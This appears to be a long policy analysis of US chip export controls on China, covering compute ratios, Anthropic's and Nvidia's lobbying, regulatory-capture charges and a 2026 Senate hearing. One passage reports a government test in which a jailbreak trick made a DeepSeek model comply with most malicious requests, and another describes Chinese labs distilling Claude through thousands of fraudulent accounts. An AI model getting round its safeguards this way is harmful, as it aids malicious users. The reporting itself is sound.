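A trained model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, but running it is expensive because every answer requires calculation and a chip can do only so much at once. A lab that wants twice as many AI agents at work needs roughly twice as many chips. Even if China trained or stole a model as good as the best American one, with fewer chips it could not run as many copies.

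Amodei's June essay shows why the number of copies might matter. A country with 100 million AI "geniuses" could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence, and other tasks. A country with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have only 10 million, enough for one of those tasks.

Running models has also become part of training them. A reasoning model learns by attempting many problems, and the developer's software reinforces the attempts that succeed. City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, made this point in arguing against exports of the H20, a chip whose strength is inference, or running models. It counted at least 1.3 million H20s meant for Chinese buyers in 2025, which would have been the largest block of inference chips in China.

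More chips also let a company serve more customers and build better products, which brings in more revenue to spend on research, so the Carnegie Endowment expects a lead in compute to compound. Nvidia makes a very similar argument about its own research budget. Both arguments are weaker when investors will pay for research in advance.

### China's strengths and its shortage

The Council on Foreign Relations says China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, leaving chips as the only American advantage. In his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) also says China is strong in many of these areas and calls compute the likely decisive factor.

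China's AI chips are less powerful than American ones, and China makes fewer of them. In December 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied a gap of seventeen times by late 2027. Even on the Council's generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its total output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

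Anthropic's comment to BIS uses performance per watt instead. On that measure, Nvidia's chips improved by 167% between 2020 and 2024, while Huawei's improved by 14% between 2019 and 2024. This is weaker evidence, since a country with plenty of cheap electricity can tolerate inefficient chips more easily than a shortage of chips.

Some Chinese sources agree that computing power is scarce. Anthropic's comment quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on the difficulty caused by the chip embargo. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp of Chinese commentators who want to buy American chips because they see access to advanced compute as China's greatest barrier in AI.

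China may lack money as well as chips. Anthropic itself says that Chinese labs don't have the revenue and capital to compete, and in late 2025 American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese cloud companies were. The Council thinks the Chinese companies spent so little mainly because they couldn't buy enough chips to fill more data centres. That seems plausible, given that the state-owned Bank of China had pledged about $140 billion for AI computing centres.

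Harithas questions whether national totals are the right measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, many of them weaker. But he thought China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and perhaps the clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 that would follow. He thinks the controls will matter most when a single model requires millions of chips, which he expects by about 2030.

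### How a sale changes the ratio

Suppose the US has 10 units of compute and China has 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the real ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If Nvidia then sells China half a unit while chips are scarce, American buyers get half a unit less. They would lose nothing if supply were unlimited, because Nvidia could make more chips.

The last column of the table gives the delay before China could train a model as good as today's best American one. It uses Amodei's guess that efficiency improves fourfold a year. A country with a tenth of the compute has to wait until methods are ten times as efficient, which takes log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The calculation assumes that both countries know the same methods, that each puts the same share of its chips into its best model, and that China gets no further chips in the meantime.

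| Illustration | US | China | Ratio | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 19.9 |
| China gains 0.5, American buyers lose 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 to 1 | 16.0 |
| China gains 0.5, supply is unlimited | 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 to 1 | 16.4 |
| American buyers lose 0.5, China gains nothing | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 19.5 |

Most of the change comes from China's gain, because half a unit is 50% of China's compute but only 5% of America's. The January 2026 rule requires a promise that no American order will be delayed, but this addresses only America's smaller loss. The cap at half of American shipments limits China's gain, but AI Frontiers calculates that it could still allow as many as 2 million H200s.

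The Council on Foreign Relations considered a larger sale, of three million H200s. That would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia was due to produce in 2026, but China could not make that much itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, with nearly three times the capacity of the largest AI data centre then operating. But China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith, and shipments since then have been small.

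The illustration also assumes that Huawei has no spare capacity, and the Institute for Progress expects even Huawei's peak output to fall well short of Chinese demand.

The actual delay is much shorter than 20 months. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more, and blames smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation for keeping it so short. Harithas's point about concentration offers another explanation, that a Chinese lab with a large share of its country's chips may not be far behind any one American lab. If he is right, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

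### Why the next few years

The time gained by denying China chips matters more if powerful AI is close. Amodei says that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period will very likely fall within those years. He also expects each generation of AI to help design the next, so an early leader could widen its lead. In January 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. By June 2026 he was saying that another year or two of scaling would probably be enough.

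If powerful AI took until 2040 instead, China would have many years to build its own chip industry, and the US would have given up sales for an advantage that ended before powerful AI arrived. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore accept the other three premises and still favour selling chips to China.

Anthropic's comment to BIS gives another reason for acting early. American chips keep improving while the limit on what China may buy stays fixed, so by 2027 a country restricted to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. Anthropic says chips double in power about every two years. The first controls set their limit near Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and seven years of doubling at that rate would make chips about 11 times as powerful.

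The estimate depends on Washington not changing the limit. The H200 is about three times as fast as the A100, so a Chinese lab that could buy it freely would face a three- to fourfold disadvantage rather than an elevenfold one.

### Military and intelligence uses

China's armed forces describe their goal as "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, explains one concept behind this goal. If AI could quickly find the weak links between American ships and tanks, such as satellite connections and supply systems, Chinese forces could attack those links during a battle instead of destroying the ships and tanks one by one. The paper also argues that selling only to civilian companies offers no protection, because Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion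 gives the armed forces access to commercial technology.

Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. It adds that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have been the first to use a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. Amodei also worries that dictators, who have always needed people to carry out their orders and have sometimes been refused, might avoid that problem by using AI systems to watch and police their populations.

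These uses are real, but not all of them need much compute. An army can probably run a drone-control model on a few thousand chips, which China has. Denying China millions more would hold back the most capable models and very large deployments, such as surveillance of a whole population. The military premise therefore supports broad denial only when combined with the first premise, that the largest amounts of compute produce capabilities that smaller amounts do not.

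### Conflict and cooperation

Anthropic's aims can sound threatening from Beijing. Amodei wrote in January 2025 of a "unipolar world" in which the US and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead". A government that expects to fall that far behind has reason to hide its projects, refuse to cooperate, or even attack while it still can. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He worries about an autocracy having these abilities, but Chinese planners could have the same worry about the US.

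Anthropic replies that a close race would be worse because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to fear a close race, but they don't remove the danger that China might act while it is falling behind.

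The company also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the US has a large lead, but it offers no example of Beijing making concessions because of one. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as unquestionable, and on this point the criticism seems fair. In one recent case, the US made the concession. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one, and Feith says the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

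Amodei's last answer is that exclusion need not be permanent. He says the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that everyone, including people in China, should share AI's benefits in science and medicine. His proposed coalition would admit any country that met its standards, and would ideally include the whole world eventually. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, so the Communist Party would have to change how it governs before China could join. The offer may appeal to undecided countries, but it is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

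### What a lead of months is worth

If American models are only several months ahead, a sceptic may doubt that the lead is worth the lost sales. Armies and industries take years to adopt new technology, and by then a rival will have an equally good model.

A few months can matter a lot in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Defenders who get such a tool first can fix their software before attackers have anything as good. Amodei told the news site Axios, in remarks carried by Finviz, that cutting off the chip supply would provide "the time and the buffer" to handle AI's dangers.

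Anthropic also thinks the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the US closed the loopholes. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, but three years is longer than the lead his company considers achievable. A lead of 12 to 24 months would have such an effect only if AI began to improve itself so quickly that each month mattered much more than it does now.

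The buffer also helps only if American developers use it to test and repair their models. Export controls may ease the pressure from Chinese labs, but American labs would still be racing one another. To address that, Amodei proposes a separate law under which outside experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block their release.

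## The charge that AI labs want to hold back cheaper Chinese rivals

The export controls that Amodei wants would make Chinese labs less useful to the Chinese military. They would also make those labs weaker competitors to Anthropic, and critics on the left and the right suspect that this is his real reason for supporting the controls.

### Who makes the charge

Nvidia made this charge in May 2025, just after Anthropic published its proposals for the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these claims "tall tales" and told American firms to focus on innovation. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that Nvidia had accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

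TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) gives the full sentence, which is less direct: "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." It followed a remark that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, so the spokesperson was partly predicting that controls would fail. But the spokesperson was responding to Anthropic, and "manipulate" implies a motive. Anthropic replied that "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company."

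David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge that October. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was complaining about state laws on AI models, which he said were hurting American startups, and not about chips or China. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

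Sacks extended his argument to Chinese models in July 2026. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could become a "dystopian hellscape". Sacks treated the post as a confession of a regulatory capture strategy. Ball later said he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese AI.

Conservative commentators have made similar accusations in the Washington Examiner. In *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* (2026), the columnist Kelly Sloan accused Amodei of wanting barriers to entry, like a New York cab driver protecting his trade. In *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, wrote that Anthropic cared more about its "regulatory capture scheme" than about America winning the AI race, and that it wanted to lock Americans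 out of Chinese AI products.

*The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), from the left-wing magazine Jacobin, describes the supposed struggle with China as a "convenient shield" for an industry that wants to avoid democratic control. This description fits companies that cite China when they oppose regulation, but it fits Anthropic less well because Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own models.

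Jacobin returned to the subject in November with *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), whose subtitle calls the scandal "A Gift to China Hawks and AI Giants". Nvidia's board had removed Huang over a relationship with a business executive whom press reports described as a Chinese spy, an allegation that senior American officials said they could not confirm. The board took him back after 11 days, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Huang had been the most effective opponent of the controls, so his absence helped their supporters, but that does not show that any AI company had a part in the scandal.

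In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai give a more detailed account of Anthropic's motives. They argue that mandatory testing of frontier models would add little to Anthropic's work, because it already does such testing, but would burden startups, universities and open-source developers. They explain its support for chip controls differently, as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. That explanation is weak for the period when the administration was loosening the controls, because calling the H200 sales "crazy", as Amodei did in January 2026, was unlikely to win its favour.

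Sacks in 2025, Sloan and the Fudan scholars all see the commercial motive mainly behind rules on AI models. Sloan calls Amodei's security concern about chips "valid" but would still sell them to China. A critic who extends the charge to chip controls has to explain how those controls would make money for an American lab.

### How a rival's higher costs can pay

The usual explanation comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money at once and may never earn it back. It can do better by raising the competitor's costs. The competitor then produces less, and the company can raise its price or gain market share right away, even if the competitor never closes. Salop and Scheffman include government regulation among the ways to raise a competitor's costs.

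Their model has one large company that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. Suppose a new rule adds an amount *M* to what it costs the rivals to produce one more unit. They cut back, and the price that customers will pay for the large company's existing output rises by

*M* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *r*)).

Here *s* is the large company's market share, *e* measures how readily customers buy less when the price rises, and *r* measures how readily rivals produce more when the price rises. The company gains if this price rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost.

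In an invented case, *M* is $4, the large company has half the market, *e* is 1 and *r* is 2, so the price rises by $2. If the rule costs the large company $1 a unit, it earns $1 more on each unit than before. If customers are more willing to go without and *e* is 3, the price rises by only $1, and the company gains nothing if it sells as many units as before.

Chip controls add little to an American lab's own costs and may even reduce them, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China remain available to American buyers. That effect is uncertain. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the registration statement for its stock-market listing, warned investors that the controls had already affected how chips were allocated worldwide and could change the price of computing power. Even so, Chinese labs bear most of the cost, as the theory requires.

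In his version of the charge, Decker suggests that Anthropic lobbied for export controls on Nvidia chips because its competitors rely on those chips. He is wrong about this. OpenAI does rely on them, but it buys them in the US, where export controls don't restrict it.

The theory also only partly fits open-weight models. Once a Chinese lab has released a model's weights, an American company can download them and run the model on American chips in the United States. Export controls don't raise the cost of doing this. They can delay the next model or make it more expensive to train, and they can make it harder for Chinese companies to serve customers from their own data centres.

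Slower Chinese releases alone could help American labs considerably. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, may have to wait 12 months or longer between major releases instead of about six. It adds that such delays could give American providers more time to keep their professional customers. If that happens, Anthropic will benefit whether or not it intended to.

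### What is at stake in the market

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, says K3 proved more capable than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 "at a fraction of the cost". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the same comparison for the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM, which it places at or near the frontier.

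Part of the price difference comes from how the companies do business. Any cloud company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, and competition among those companies pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Anthropic alone decides who may offer Claude, and it has to recover the cost of training from what customers pay. A good open-weight model therefore threatens Anthropic's profit margin as well as its sales.

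The best evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on the service in April 2026 were Chinese, and credits their low cost and the demand from AI agents for capable open models.

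These figures probably exaggerate what American labs have lost. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare and switch between models, while many large companies buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider. Counting tokens also gives cheap and expensive models the same weight. If Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens at a tenth of the American price, they would earn only about 14% of the revenue. Still, a rise from 2% to a majority of tokens in under two years would worry competitors.

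Anthropic has warned investors that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries develop and sell products faster, according to Zhou's summary of its registration statement. The company therefore has an acknowledged commercial reason to care about Chinese competition.

Sobolik, who supports a hard line on China, sees the commercial threat as a security threat. He fears that free Chinese models could undermine America's AI companies and the economic growth that depends on them. This resembles Nvidia's argument that sales pay for research, and anyone who accepts this reasoning for Anthropic has to consider it for Nvidia too. Once a company's profits are treated as a matter of national security, it becomes very hard to tell whether its requests are selfish or patriotic.

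In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. Liu wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. DeepSeek also has a commercial interest in that view.

### Restricting Chinese models and what they learn from

The labs have also asked for measures that would affect Chinese competitors more directly than chip controls. In 2025, OpenAI urged the government to restrict the use of Chinese models. That request closely fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a ban on use can shut out a model that is already finished and free to download.

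In 2026 the labs turned their attention to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, and had routed their requests through other companies' services to hide where they came from.

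Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
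|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |

DeepSeek, the lab most discussed in Washington, accounted for about 1% of the total. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

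Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April that two other American labs, Google and xAI, had made similar accusations. The labs share an interest in making the complaint, but they run separate systems and compete with one another, so their agreement is reasonable evidence that the copying happened.

It is less clear whether this was theft. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors who do it through fake accounts, against its terms of service. The labs' position is weaker because they trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors.

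Anthropic presents the copying to policymakers mainly as a security danger, because a copied model may lack the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. It also warns investors of that danger, but adds that copying could help competitors sell similar products at lower cost. Both harms can be real, which makes the company's motive difficult to judge.

Anthropic also uses the complaint to defend chip controls. It says distillation lets foreign labs close "the competitive advantage that export controls are designed to preserve", and that large-scale copying needs advanced chips. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, similarly describes distillation as a way around the controls. The argument is only partly convincing, because a lab that learns from a stronger model saves some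 of the compute it would have spent finding good answers. Widespread copying therefore weakens chip controls without making them useless.

In April, the White House adopted the labs' commercial argument along with their security one. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies offer seemingly comparable products at a fraction of the cost, undermining the American market. He also warned that it lets them strip out security protections.

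In its February complaint, Anthropic asked AI developers, cloud providers and policymakers for a coordinated response and described its work on detecting fake accounts. It did not ask for a ban on Chinese models, so Decker's claim that the company wants to lock Americans out of Chinese AI goes further than the complaint. OpenAI's 2025 request is much better evidence for the charge.

### What Anthropic spends on lobbying

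Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Export controls were among the main subjects, and the company's lobbyists met members of Congress and officials at the Commerce Department, which writes those controls.

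Anthropic's lobbying spending began growing earlier. It spent $1.01 million on its own lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, which tracks federal disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 344% higher than a year before, while OpenAI spent $1 million. Anthropic was also tripling its policy team and opening a permanent Washington office, and a spokesperson told Axios in *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) that the company would keep advocating chip controls.

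Anthropic also hires outside firms and has paid two of them, Aquia Group and Continental Strategy, nearly $1 million since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Continental received $180,000 by Legis1's count. Aquia's filings mention export controls and the GAIN AI Act, according to Congress.wiki. The bill would have given American chip buyers, including Anthropic, priority, so the company stood to gain as a customer as well as a competitor.

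The filings are poor evidence of motive. A company has to report its total lobbying spending and the subjects its lobbyists raised, but not how much it spent on each subject or which side it took. Much of the increase in early 2026 probably came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, since its first-quarter filing lists defence procurement and acceptable use. The term "export controls" became ambiguous in June, when the Commerce Department briefly applied such controls to Anthropic's own models, so some of the second-quarter lobbying under that heading may have been against a control. The quarterly reports also leave out campaign donations, so they understate a company's political spending.

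The filings also don't show that the lobbying worked. The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule two weeks after Anthropic asked for a stricter version, and later approved the H200 sales that Amodei opposed. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power gave Anthropic part of what it wanted, but many members of Congress and security officials also wanted the rule. A charge of capture needs some evidence that the company changed the government's position, and up to the autumn of 2026 most of the important decisions on chips went against Anthropic.

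### Testing Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's reply to Nvidia, that national security is bigger than any one company, doesn't answer the accusation. Nvidia would agree, and argue that selling chips serves national security. The worry is that self-interest affects what a company believes security requires. People at Anthropic could be sincere and still find the evidence for controls more persuasive because they help their employer.

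A better defence is that Anthropic gives up some revenue by refusing to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The loss in China itself is perhaps not very large, because the government there could restrict American models anyway. The refusal also hasn't kept Chinese labs from using Claude, as the 16 million exchanges show.

Defenders can also point out that every American lab benefits if Chinese labs have fewer chips, while Anthropic alone has quarrelled publicly with Nvidia, one of its suppliers. A purely selfish company might let others argue for the controls. But a company will pay for something that also helps its competitors if its own share of the benefit exceeds what it spends. Suppose weaker Chinese competition were worth $100 million a year to American labs and Anthropic received a fifth of that. It could spend $8 million a year on lobbying and still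 be $12 million better off.

Anthropic's share may well be larger than its rivals'. The Chinese labs that copied Claude wanted its skill at coding and running agents, and the Asia Society says agents are also driving demand for Chinese open models. Customers who run agents are the ones Anthropic most needs to keep.

Anthropic also risks less than some of its competitors by quarreling with Nvidia. Huang has said that Anthropic accounts for all the growth in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Big Technology, a newsletter that reported the remark, notes that OpenAI is the only one of the top three AI labs that relies on Nvidia. Huang was exaggerating to suggest that his rivals had only one important customer, but Anthropic clearly has other places to buy compute. Google and Amazon, two of its largest investors, sell it that compute and compete with Nvidia, so they are unlikely to object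 to the quarrel.

The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour is that many people without an AI model to sell agree with it. When the administration lifted its ban on the H20 in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2025). They had no obvious reason to protect Claude's market share, so their letter shows that people can reach Anthropic's conclusion without sharing its incentives.

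Some of this expert opinion is less independent than it looks. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) reports that one of the four people who choose most of Anthropic's directors also heads a prominent national security think tank. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the AI industry has also influenced Washington's thinking about China. The Biden administration's controls were based partly on a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. AI companies helped spread that belief, so an analyst who holds it may be repeating an industry argument without being paid to do so.

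Independent experts also disagree with one another. Brookings and ITIF, which don't design chips, have supported selling some chips to China. If Anthropic can treat the analysts who agree with it as proof of its good faith, Nvidia can do the same.

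## The charge that Nvidia bent government policy to protect its sales

On 3 December 2026, at a hearing attended by Jensen Huang, two senators from opposite parties accused Nvidia of putting profit ahead of security. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the main questions were how Huang had raised his company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and why the government had let him. She accused him of lying about smuggling as "part of a deliberate strategy", lobbying to kill chip provisions in the previous year's defence bill, and giving money to causes close to President Trump, and said he "sure got what he wanted", according to the text in YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

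Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, was more careful. In the transcript Hendrix published, he promised a search for facts and "not a witch hunt". He also said, "Profit will never come before patriotism," and asked whether the country could trust "supposedly American companies" with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". But he mostly wanted to know whether companies had evaded the rules, while Warren also alleged that Huang had kept the rules loose and the enforcement weak.

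Only Warren's charge is about regulatory capture. Capture is separate from rule-breaking, since a company can do either without the other. To show capture, Warren would need evidence that Nvidia's influence moved the government away from the public interest.

Warren had been pressing Huang for a year. Three days after Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, she called for Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). Huang declined to appear at a public hearing in June 2026, and she complained about this in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). A month later, he had a private dinner with Republican senators. In another statement on the committee's website, Warren asked whether he was using such meetings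 to kill bills that would keep chips from China's military.

### Lobbying Congress

Nvidia won its first fight over the defence bill. Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach their own bills to it. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wanted to attach the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing and that it was dropped. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Lobbying disclosures don't divide spending by bill, so that figure may include other work.

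Nvidia also works through the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip companies' trade body, whose board has long included Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. He helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Many of the association's other members also sell to China, so the whole sum can't be attributed to Nvidia.

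Both sums are tiny compared with what Nvidia could gain. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. If $5 million of lobbying raised Nvidia's chance of winning that market by one percentage point, it would add $500 million in expected sales. Stigler's theory predicts heavy lobbying when a few companies stand to gain so much, but that incentive doesn't show that the lobbying changed anyone's vote.

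The second fight has gone worse for Nvidia. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 lawmakers had moved to put three export-control measures into the 2027 defence bill, and that Beijing objected. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott gave the three bills the last approval they needed.

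According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Trump had already refused to allow sales of a version of Blackwell to China in 2025, so the ban would largely turn his policy into law. Congress's power to block licences could cost Nvidia more, because Nvidia needs licences to sell the H200 to China.

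All of this is ordinary lobbying. Companies are entitled to petition Congress, and Anthropic supported two of the same bills. Members heard both sides. They sided with Nvidia in 2025 but now seem ready to vote against it.

### Access to the president and the Commerce Department

Influence on the executive branch is harder to judge because so much of it happens in private. Huang met Trump shortly before both big reversals of 2025. They met on 10 July, four days before Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales to China. On 3 December Huang met Trump again and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). Trump approved the H200 sales five days later.

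The timing is suggestive, but Huang's access did not always get him what he wanted. He went to a $1 million dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in April 2025, and the government stopped H20 sales that same month. Trump also refused to allow Blackwell sales only weeks before he approved the H200. Some of Trump's advisers believed the market-share argument too, so he might have approved the H200 without hearing from Huang, though it is difficult to say how much of the advisers' belief came from Huang.

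Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, had more regular contact with the government, speaking several times a day with officials, including Lutnick, according to the sources CBS News interviewed. Lutnick runs the department that contains BIS, the agency that decides Nvidia's licences. A company with licence applications pending has legitimate reasons to call often. But if opponents of the sales had much less contact, officials may have come to see the issue largely as Nvidia did.

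Warren asked Huang whether Nvidia had played down the risk of military use when it applied for licences. Huang answered that Nvidia had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Any applicant would make the best case for itself. But it would be evidence of capture if BIS accepted the argument without checking it, or if BIS analysts rejected it and their superiors overruled them to please Nvidia.

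Nvidia's defenders can reply that an elected president chose the policy openly. Trump announced the H200 decision himself, BIS published the conditions, and voters can judge him on both. In his written Senate statement, Huang similarly said that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." This reply is a good answer to the classic theory of capture, in which an industry wins over a specialised agency that few voters watch. It is less effective against Warren's suspicion that Trump had reasons to please Nvidia unrelated to the merits of the sales.

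Whether the H200 approval harmed the public depends on whether the market-share argument is right. Someone who thinks the sales make the US safer can accept that Huang persuaded Trump and still see nothing wrong, so evidence of Huang's access to Trump can't settle the disagreement.

### Donations, payments and shares

Warren said Huang gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia pledged $25 million towards the White House ballroom. Under questioning, Huang confirmed the ballroom donation but described it as his own, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times.

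The administration may have asked for the ballroom money. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had revealed in a closed-door interview on 1 December that the administration "had solicited a donation from Nvidia", Curi of Axios reported.

Such a request would put more of the blame on the government. Officials who ask for money from a company whose licences they control are using their power over it, which economists call rent extraction. The company may pay both to avoid punishment and in the hope of a favour. There is no public evidence that anyone traded a licence for a donation. Still, a regulated company's $25 million gift to a president's favourite project goes well beyond ordinary lobbying, whoever suggested it.

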